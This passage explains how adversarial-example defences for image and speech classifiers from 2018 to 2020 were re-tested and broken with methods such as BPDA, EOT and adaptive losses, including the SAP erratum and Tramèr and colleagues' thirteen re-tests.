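By early 2018 iterative attacks such as PGD had become a standard test, and new defences appeared to resist them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the defences accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. In a talk on the study, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defence papers, of which nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. They re-tested all nine, leaving out two papers with provable guarantees and one that claimed only black-box robustness.

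One of the nine, by Ma and colleagues, proposed a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) for detecting adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend LID as a defence. Athalye and colleagues included it because the paper also argued that the resulting detector was hard to evade.

Athalye and colleagues examined every paper that met their criteria, whereas researchers who break a single defence may have picked it because it looked weak. The results from Athalye and colleagues are therefore better evidence of how often such claims of robustness failed, at least at one conference in one year.

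Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence within the threat model its authors had chosen. The attacker had white-box access but could not predict the random numbers that a randomised defence would draw. The attacks ran for between 100 and 10,000 steps. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they used 1,000 pictures and counted an attack as a success only if it produced a particular wrong label, chosen at random. They did this because many ImageNet classes are so similar that a mistake between them means little, such as calling a German shepherd a Dobermann.

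Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from a defence's design. In defensive distillation, by contrast, training saturated the softmax as a side effect. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

| Defence | Idea | Data set | Budget | Reported accuracy | Re-measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
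| Thermometer encoding | Turn each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | Also train on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the picture | ImageNet | L2 0.01 | Over 60% | 0% |
| LID | Detect unusual distances to neighbouring pictures | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | Authors' adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
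| Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) | Switch off neurons at random | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | Given as curves | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Change the picture's size and position at random | ImageNet | L∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Move the picture towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replace the picture with the nearest one a generator can make | MNIST | L2 0.005 | 96% | 55% |
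| Adversarial training | Train on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Train on examples made against an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.031 is 8/256, almost the same as the usual 8/255. The two L2 budgets are not comparable because the papers scaled the distance differently. The table's budget for the input transformations comes from the detailed account by Athalye and colleagues, whose summary gives 0.005 instead.

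"Completely" refers to each defence on its own. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training still had 30% robust accuracy, but this was lower than the roughly 50% for adversarial training alone.

### Shattered gradients

Athalye and colleagues use "shattered gradients" for gradients that are missing or wrong. An operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, is the usual cause, but numerical errors can also produce them. Thermometer encoding, the input transformations and LID all fall into this category.

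"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack defences that contain an operation with no useful gradient. A neural network computes its output in a forward pass and its gradients in a backward pass. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces that operation with a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

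The simplest case is a denoiser g that cleans up a picture before a classifier f sees it. Since a denoiser should return something close to its input, g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can treat its derivative as 1. At a picture x̂, this gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In words, the attacker denoises the picture, computes the classifier's gradient there, and applies it to the original picture.

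Suppose a picture has only two pixels, with values of 0.48 and 0.42, and the denoiser rounds each to the nearest tenth. The classifier computes the score 3u₁ − 2u₂ − 0.55 from the rounded values u₁ and u₂, and labels the picture correctly while the score is positive. A very small change to either pixel does not affect the rounded values, so the true gradient is zero and PGD cannot change the picture. If the attacker replaces the denoiser with the identity on the backward pass, the gradient is (3, −2). To reduce the score, the attacker lowers the first pixel and raises the second, each by 0.02 per step.

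| Step | Picture | After rounding | Score with the denoiser | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48, 0.42 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.46, 0.44 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.44, 0.46 | 0.4, 0.5 | −0.35 | −0.15 |

After two steps the defended classifier gives the wrong label, and neither pixel has changed by more than 0.04. The last column shows why the denoiser has to stay in the forward pass. An attacker who removed it from both passes would stop after one step, with a picture that does not fool the defended classifier. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the operation in both passes failed completely against PixelDefend and was far less effective against thermometer encoding than replacing it only in the backward pass.

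BPDA also works for operations that do not resemble the identity, as long as the attacker can find a smooth function that approximates them. It usually takes more steps than an ordinary attack, because each gradient is slightly wrong.

#### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding*, by Buckman and colleagues, proposed replacing each colour value with a row of digits that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. For l levels, digit k is 1 if the value x is greater than k/l. Athalye and colleagues replaced these abrupt switches with ramps on the backward pass:

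$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\,0),\,1\big)$$

Rounding each ramp up to a whole number gives back the original code. (Athalye and colleagues wrote that rounding down does this, apparently a slip.)

Buckman and colleagues designed an adaptive attack for the encoded inputs, which left 50% accuracy on a network without adversarial training. BPDA left 1% at half the budget and 0% at the full budget. Buckman and colleagues also used their attack for adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy for the resulting network. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with the original attack, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. They attributed the poor result to the training, which had prepared the network only for the weaker attack.

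#### Input transformations and LID

Guo and colleagues tested five transformations: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, and two ways of rebuilding a picture. One drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly, and the other assembles the picture from pieces of clean pictures. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against the colour reduction and the compression. For the two rebuilding methods, which are also random, they combined BPDA with averaging over the randomness. Accuracy fell to 0% even at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues considered.

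LID summarises how far a picture lies from its nearest neighbours, measured inside the network. Ma and colleagues tried to evade their own detector with an attack that penalised suspicious LID values, but the attack never succeeded. According to Athalye and colleagues, the penalty misdirected the attack because it pulled the picture towards or away from its current neighbours, although those neighbours change as the picture moves.

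Rather than repair this attack, they ignored the detector and generated examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of these as ordinary pictures, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures. The detailed account gives 2% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, while the summary gives 5% at 0.031. The 5% may include the 3% of examples that the detector caught, but that would not explain the different budgets. On either set of figures, an attacker could defeat the method without knowing about it.

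### Randomised defences

A randomised defence changes the network or the picture by chance each time it runs, which gives what Athalye and colleagues call stochastic gradients. A gradient computed from one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. Their remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), came from earlier work by Athalye and others on physical objects that fool classifiers. The attacker tries to fool the network on average over the random transformations t, using

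$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Here T is the distribution of transformations, and t₁ to t_k are random draws from it. The attacker makes new draws at every step.

Xie and colleagues resized each ImageNet picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at random in a frame of 331 by 331, giving 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. In their strongest test, the attacker targeted a small, fixed set of combinations, and accuracy was 32.8% on pictures that the network had originally classified correctly. Xie and colleagues considered an attack on many more combinations computationally impossible. But EOT only requires enough random combinations to estimate the average over all of them. Athalye and colleagues used it to make the network give the wrong label they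 had chosen for every picture, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) switches off neurons in each layer at random, mostly those with weak activity, and strengthens the rest to compensate. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) tested it mainly against FGSM, with gradients averaged over random draws, and also against an iterative attack. Athalye and colleagues wrote that the evaluation used only a single gradient step, which was not quite fair to the published paper. Their own attack averaged gradients over ten draws at each of many steps and reduced accuracy to 0%, although they had made a mistake in rebuilding the defence.

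### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences run a long computation on each picture before classifying it. The gradient of this computation is a product with one factor for each operation, so it can become too small or too large for an attacker to use. For example, a hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.5 multiply to about 10¹⁷.

PixelDefend assumes that adversarial examples are improbable pictures. It uses a generative model, which estimates how likely a picture is, to change each pixel in turn towards a more probable value. Song and colleagues thought that attacking the whole system was impractical because the gradients vanish and take a lot of computation. BPDA avoids both problems by leaving the pixel-by-pixel process out of the backward pass, and it reduced accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%. Athalye and colleagues used a newer version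 of the generative model because a trained copy was available, so the system they attacked was similar but not identical to the original. They also found that PixelDefend added no robustness to a network that already had adversarial training.

#### Reparameterisation and Defense-GAN

The remedy that Athalye and colleagues proposed for this problem is reparameterisation. Instead of searching over pictures x, the attacker searches over another variable z and builds the picture from it:

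$$x = h(z), \quad\text{where } g(h(z)) = h(z) \text{ for all } z$$

The function h must be differentiable and produce only pictures that the defence's long computation g leaves unchanged. The attacker can then skip g and use the gradient of f(h(z)).

They tried this on Defense-GAN, which uses a generator G trained to turn random codes z into pictures of digits. For every input, the defence searches for the code whose picture is closest and classifies that picture instead. The attacker looks for a generated picture that is close to the original but gets the wrong label:

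$$\min_z\;\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(G(z))$$

The second term penalises pictures that do not fool the classifier. The search succeeded for every picture, with changes 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave the altered pictures unchanged, so it would fail.

The real system's search is imperfect and often ends at a different code, which moves the picture away from the adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues therefore turned to BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 55%. This was the only defence they could not break completely, and the only one on which they reported using reparameterisation.

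The budget was also large. A per-pixel distance of 0.0051 on a 784-pixel digit is an ordinary L2 distance of about 4, while fooling the undefended network took an average change of 1.45. In the detector study, Carlini and Wagner had found that people could begin to notice changes of about 3.8.

In the 2018 talk, Carlini posed the complete defeat of Defense-GAN as a challenge. A later revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) met it. The new attack also searched among generated pictures, but averaged the loss over small random shifts so that an example would still work if the defence moved it slightly. Accuracy fell to 3% at the same budget, or 5% with the settings recommended in the original Defense-GAN paper. The earlier 55% was therefore due more to the limits of the 2018 attack than to the strength of the defence.

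### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest masked gradients:

1. One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, although the white-box attacker knows more.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time.
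4. Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
5. A considerably larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Some of these signs were already visible in the original papers. Buckman and colleagues reported 80% accuracy for thermometer encoding under their white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples made on another network. An attack that could change the input without limit fooled the weakest version of Defense-GAN 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. The attack on LID was also unlimited and never succeeded. These figures should have raised doubts about the attacks, but the papers presented them as evidence of robustness.

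A defence that shows none of the signs may still have masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the list might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that the list is not a conclusive test.

### The two defences that held up

Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues or in a related method by Na and colleagues. Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered pictures:

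$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta;\,y;\,F_\theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the loss under the worst change δ within the budget, and Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights θ. Training with this method depends on useful gradients, and the method does not hide them from the attacker.

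The re-measured 47% was slightly above the reported 45.8%, and later, stronger attacks lowered it by only a few points. Mądry and colleagues had also checked for every warning sign on the list. Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training was difficult to apply to data sets as large as ImageNet, and that training against L∞ changes gave only limited protection against attacks that used other distances.

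Na and colleagues trained one network, generated adversarial examples against it with an iterative attack, and added them to the training data of a second network. They reported only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, while the network of Mądry and colleagues had over 70% at the same budget. The low figure was accurate, and Athalye and colleagues attributed it to proper testing, since Na and colleagues had used the strong Carlini–Wagner attack.

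### Two defences from CVPR 2018

*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, April 2018) re-tested two more defences, both from a large computer-vision conference. Both clean up ImageNet pictures before classification. Pixel Deflection swaps random pixels for neighbouring ones and then smooths the result, while the High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser cleans the picture with a neural network. Accuracy fell to 0% for both at an L∞ budget of 4/255, which is smaller than the original papers had considered.

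Athalye and Carlini needed BPDA to attack Pixel Deflection, but ordinary PGD was enough for the denoiser, which is differentiable and not random. They ran PGD on the denoiser and the classifier together. Liao and colleagues, who proposed the denoiser, had used "white-box" for an attacker who knew the classifier but was unaware of the denoiser. The new result assumes a different threat model, so it does not contradict their measurements. However, Carlini and Wagner had considered the unaware attacker extremely weak, and had included it in the detector study only to show that some defences failed even against such an attacker.

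### Replies and a mistake in the re-test

Defence authors published few direct replies. Goodfellow, a co-author of the thermometer encoding paper, also co-wrote *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which acknowledged that Athalye and colleagues had broken several white-box defences. Guo and colleagues suggested privately that their defence might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how it patched pictures together. Athalye and colleagues mentioned this in a footnote, but they had tested a different threat model.

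The most substantial reply concerned SAP. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020), Dhillon, who helped develop the defence, and Carlini, who helped develop the attack, found that the 2018 study had not tested SAP as designed.

The original method runs the network many times on each picture and averages the outputs. Carlini, who took sole responsibility for the error, had left out the averaging. This lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, and to restore it he had doubled the number of random draws that decide which neurons stay on. More draws leave more neurons on, so the attack had less randomness to overcome.

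Dhillon and Carlini corrected this by using the original number of draws and averaging 100 runs. The 2018 attack then stopped working, and accuracy remained at the level Dhillon and colleagues had claimed. Even after more than 10,000 steps, the attack produced the chosen wrong label less than half the time.

They next looked for warning signs and found that adversarial examples made on the undefended network fooled SAP 70% of the time, more often than the direct attack did. This suggested repairing the attack with BPDA, so they kept the random switching on the forward pass and took the gradients from the undefended network on the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 0.1%, so the original verdict on SAP was right even though the evidence for it had been faulty.

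Re-testers can make such mistakes whenever they have to rebuild a defence. Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of the ten detectors, even by asking for it, and complete code was available for only four of the nine ICLR defences when Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper. Dhillon and Carlini could trace the SAP error only because both sides had eventually published their code.

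## Re-tests of defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

After the failures of 2017 and 2018, researchers increasingly tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of how a defence works. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences to see whether the reported figures had become reliable, and found that all thirteen were less robust than reported.

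### The thirteen defences

Tramèr and colleagues selected defences from the leading machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They wanted each defence to illustrate a distinct idea, so if two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. Because the sample was not random, the results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for all defences of the period. But they reported results for every defence they initially selected, so they did not leave out any that held up.

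According to the study, four of the thirteen papers had no explicit adaptive evaluation: those on the sparse Fourier transform, the Max-Mahalanobis loss, error-correcting codes and EMPIR. The other nine are the better test of whether the papers' own adaptive attacks had solved the problem.

All thirteen papers claimed white-box robustness, and Tramèr and colleagues used the same kind of threat model as each paper. Budgets in the table are L∞ distances unless marked otherwise.

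| Defence | Idea | Test | Reported | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keep only the largest values in each layer | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Detect unusual reactions to noise | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.4% detected | 0% detected |
| Generative classifiers | Model how each class produces pictures | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No single figure | 1% or less |
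| Sparse Fourier transform | Compress the picture first | MNIST, L0 | Over 75% at 55 pixels | Median of 14.8 pixels to fool it |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Train with a different loss | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Give each network a different two-way task | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Train several networks to differ | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
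| EMPIR | Combine networks of different numerical precision | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% |
| Temporal dependency | Compare transcripts of part and all of a recording | Speech | Some attacks failed even with no limit | Every attack succeeded |
| Mixup inference | Blend the picture with others | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Delete random pixels and rebuild the picture | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
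| ME-Net, with adversarial training | The same | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, classifier plus detectors | Train one detector per class on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 30% | 11% |
| The same, detectors only | The same | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55% | 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Check reactions to both noise and attacks | CIFAR-10 | No single figure | 0% |

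Tramèr and colleagues measured the 24% for the Max-Mahalanobis loss before adapting their attack. They obtained the first figures for ME-Net by repeating the original attack, and their results agreed with the published ones.

Ten of the thirteen defences were little or no better than an undefended model. Mixup inference kept 43.9% accuracy, but the network it was applied to already had 42.5% from robust training. Only ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training kept some robustness that might be due to the defence.

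Athalye and colleagues had needed new techniques such as BPDA to break the defences of 2018. Tramèr and colleagues used only existing techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They concluded that the defences' designers had the tools they needed but had not used them properly.

### k-Winners-Take-All

Most image classifiers use an activation function called ReLU, which sets negative values inside the network to zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced it with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The version with the best results kept about a tenth of the values. They intended the change to destroy the gradients that attackers use.

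Suppose a layer produces the values 3.00 and 2.99 and replaces the smaller one with zero, and the next layer subtracts the second value from the first. The result is 3.00. If a tiny change to the picture raises the second value to 3.01, the result jumps to −3.01. This jump can't be predicted from the gradient just before it.

Xiao and colleagues knew about BPDA but thought it would fail. They knew of no smooth approximation to their function, and expected any approximation to accumulate errors from layer to layer. The worst result in their tests was 50.7% accuracy for a network with adversarial training, compared with 43.6% for the same kind of network with ReLU. (Tramèr and colleagues give the first figure as 50.0%.)

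They also checked whether black-box attacks worked better than white-box ones, a known warning sign of masked gradients, and found that they did not. However, their black-box attacks all used adversarial examples made on other networks. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that such attacks are often weak unless those networks are very similar to the one being attacked. Even the best typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robustness or less.

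Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the classifier's scores along a random direction from a picture. Although the picture changed by at most 0.1%, the plot had flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, so a gradient described only the stretch where it was computed.

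The attacker therefore needed the general slope over a wider area. A standard way to estimate it is to compare the loss at pairs of points on opposite sides of the picture:

$$g(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[L(x+\delta_j,y)-L(x-\delta_j,y)\big]\,\delta_j$$

Each δ is a random shift with standard deviation σ, and M is the number of points. If the loss is higher at x + δ than at x − δ, the estimate moves towards δ. With enough points, the individual jumps average out and the overall slope remains.

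Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 points with a standard deviation of 8/255 and ran the attack for 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.16% with adversarial training and to 0% without it. Their shorter account of the method describes comparisons of this kind, but the formula in the longer one averages the gradients at the shifted points. Comparing losses fits their explanation better, because gradients taken on the flat stretches would still miss the jumps.

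### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector based on the idea that adversarial examples are unusually sensitive to noise. The detector adds random noise to a picture many times and measures how much the predicted class's lead over each other class shrinks. For predicted class y, another class i and logits z, the shrinkage is

$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x) = \big[z(x)_y - z(x)_i\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_y - z(x+\delta)_i\big]$$

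The first bracket is the lead without noise, and the second is the average lead with noise δ. If the lead over any class shrinks by more than a set threshold, the detector rejects the picture.

The detector caught 99.1% of adversarial examples made with ordinary PGD and rejected 0.2% of unaltered pictures. Roth and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, a form of EOT that averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the picture at each step. The detector still caught 71.4% of these examples and rejected 4.5% of unaltered pictures, and they concluded that even an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it.

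The table below uses invented numbers to show why the standard attacks failed. In this example, the detector rejects any picture whose lead shrinks by more than 2.

| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Shrinkage | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Made with PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 | Yes |
| Made with the Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 | Yes |
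| Made to match an ordinary picture's logits | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | No |

PGD makes the network far too confident in the wrong class. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, so its images are barely misclassified and noise easily reverses the label. Averaging over noise makes PGD's examples more stable, but the network remains overconfident.

Tramèr and colleagues instead took an unaltered picture x_t from another class and changed the original picture until it produced nearly the same logits:

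$$\min_{x'}\;\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the resulting pictures. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise and more computation caught 10%. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged over noise as Roth and colleagues had done, but with the new loss. Detection fell to 0%, which left the detector more likely to reject an ordinary picture than an adversarial one.

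*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) had independently broken the same detector with a similar attack, which matched the average logits of a class both with and without noise. The detector detected at most 2.2% of the adversarial pictures, even when allowed to reject 5% of ordinary ones.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the defence by training a new detector on their adversarial examples. It caught 62.7% of those examples, but only 1.7% when they attacked the new detector directly. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, the final version caught 2.9%. These results suggest that retraining on known attacks could not make this kind of detector robust.

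### Error-correcting codes

Error-correcting codes add extra digits to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if a few digits arrive wrong. Verma and Swami (2019) applied this idea to a group of networks in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*. They gave each class a code of zeros and ones and trained each network to predict one digit. The defence chooses the class whose code is closest to the networks' combined output. If any two codes differ in at least five places, for example, the defence still chooses the right class when up to two digits are wrong.

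Each network has a different task, so fooling many of them at once should be hard. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. They also reported nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, but accuracy there should be about 10% at best, because that budget is enough to turn every picture grey.

Verma and Swami drew the opposite conclusion from the same results, arguing that the rapid fall in accuracy at larger budgets showed that the defence did not rely on gradient masking. One reviewer wrote in NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2019) that the idea "is evaluated sufficiently".

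Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code. The program took a logarithm of the combined output and then applied softmax, which raises e to the power of each value. The attack's loss then took another logarithm. This amounts to adding the function

$$g(y) = \log(\exp(y))$$

Mathematically, g(y) = y and its derivative is always 1, but computing g numerically can make the gradient undefined. If y is −200, exp(y) is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the common 32-bit format stores as zero. The computer then takes the logarithm of zero, and the derivative becomes zero divided by zero.

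Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps and replaced the cross-entropy loss with Carlini and Wagner's, which reduced accuracy to under 20%. They then aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, repeated it from five random starting points, and counted a success at any step, not just the last. These changes reduced accuracy to below 5%.

*Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) acknowledges that earlier versions of the idea had limited effect, and proposes adversarial training designed for these ensembles.

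### Losses that do not track success

In the previous example, the computer could not calculate useful gradients. An attack with useful gradients can also fail if it maximises the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attacker could maximise the loss and still not fool the model.

They found this problem in asymmetrical adversarial training, a defence they had expected to survive. It has one detector for each class, and in one version the class with the highest detector score wins. The original adaptive attack maximised the highest score h_i among the wrong classes:

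$$L(x',y) = \max_{i\neq y} h_i(x')$$

Suppose the scores are 6 for the correct class, dog, 4 for cat and 1 for ship. If the attack raises all three by 10, the loss increases from 4 to 14, but dog still leads by 2. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time and maximised its lead over all the others. Once that class was ahead, they raised its score further so that the defence would not reject the picture for low confidence. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

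The other version uses an ordinary classifier, then accepts or rejects the picture using the detector for the predicted class. The original attack first fooled the classifier and then used the same loss, so it could make the classifier predict "ship" while raising the score of the cat detector, which was not used in the decision. Targeting one class throughout reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so these figures are probably close to the true ones.

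A small difference of this kind may also explain the results for the temporal dependency defence, which checks speech recognition by comparing the transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full transcript. The original evaluation included an attack much like the one that eventually worked, but it sometimes failed even with no limit on how much the recording could be changed. An attack without that limit should always succeed, because it can drown out the speech.

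In the successful attack, Tramèr and colleagues steered the transcription of the first part of the audio towards the start of the phrase they wanted, rather than towards the network's current transcription. The median change needed was 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the defence. They could not confirm what had gone wrong in the original attack because its code had not been published.

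An attack with an inconsistent loss can still show that a defence is not robust. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks, but Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' probabilities because it was simpler. They knew this did not quite match the vote, and the attack still reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%. If such an attack fails, however, its failure is poor evidence of robustness.

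### Attacks on only part of a defence

The sparse Fourier defence compresses each image before the network sees it. The original evaluation used adversarial examples made for the network alone and tested whether compression neutralised them. Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in their attack, which was easy because every operation had a usable gradient. Their attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network in earlier work. The original claim of over 75% accuracy with 55 changed pixels was already implausible, since changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit.

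Other evaluations handled randomness badly. Mixup inference blends the input with randomly chosen pictures and averages the predictions. The paper ran several separate attacks and averaged the finished adversarial examples, but an average of failed attacks is unlikely to be much better than any one of them. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over the random blends at every step of the attack, and accuracy fell from 57% to 43.9%. The ME-Net paper had used BPDA to get past the step that rebuilds the picture but had not averaged over the random choice of deleted pixels. Adding this averaging (EOT) reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%.

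The generative classifier combines four terms into a score for each class, and the original attacks tried to optimise them all. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four made much difference between classes. Attacking only that term reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The classifier was also so random that it sometimes mislabelled unaltered pictures, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until it made a mistake.

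### Too few steps

The ensemble diversity defence changed only how its networks were trained, and Tramèr and colleagues saw no reason why standard attacks should fail against it. The original evaluation included many attacks, but several were close relatives of PGD and ran for only ten steps, each a tenth of the maximum change allowed per pixel. With these settings, an attack that starts from the unmodified image can change a pixel by the maximum only if all ten steps go in the same direction.

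Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

The different attack starts from a heavily altered picture and works back towards the original, as the Boundary Attack does. It did not exist when the defence came out, so the original evaluation could not have included it. But the first four changes needed only different settings for PGD, and they account for most of the fall.

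### Attacks borrowed from other defences

Authors often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it enough to the new one. Roth and colleagues, for example, tested their detector with a noise-averaging attack taken from Carlini and Wagner's break of a dropout-based detector. The attack dealt with the randomness both detectors used, but not with the new detector's sensitivity to excessive confidence.

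BPDA caused similar problems in the evaluation of *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*. This defence rejects a picture if noise changes the prediction too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the label. To test the defence, the paper combined four terms into one loss and used BPDA for the two that had no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any attack could satisfy all four terms at once, especially as the paper had not adjusted the terms' relative weights.

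The attackers evaded both checks with a simple search. They made an adversarial example that the network misclassified with high confidence, then tried points on the straight line between it and the original picture. If a point was stable under noise but too far from a change of label, they moved towards the original. If it was too sensitive to noise, they moved back towards the adversarial example. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial examples.

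Tramèr and colleagues warned other researchers not to treat their attacks as templates. They argued that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that resists it without being robust.

### How a defence can weaken adversarial training

Many authors combined their defence with adversarial training and expected the two to work better together. In several cases the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone.

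If a defence interferes with the attack used in adversarial training, the network trains on weak examples and never learns to handle strong ones. The network then looks robust when tested with the same weak attack. Thermometer encoding had already shown this effect in 2018.

ME-Net with adversarial training had 32% robust accuracy, while the same network design reached over 40% with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues thought this was probably because the attack used in training ignored the defence's randomness. For asymmetrical adversarial training, they suspected that the weakness came from training each detector to reject adversarial examples from other classes but not to recognise altered pictures of its own class.

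The largest loss of accuracy was with k-Winners-Take-All, which had 0.16% accuracy when combined with adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues had measured 43.6% for adversarial training with ReLU, though only with their own attacks. Weak training examples may not fully explain the loss, because the jumps that hide the gradient can also create new errors close to images that an ordinary network would classify correctly and confidently.

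### Defences that adapt at test time

Some defences, such as Defense-GAN, run an optimisation for every picture they classify, to clean up the picture or adjust the network itself. Researchers call these adaptive defences, whether or not the attacks on them are adaptive.

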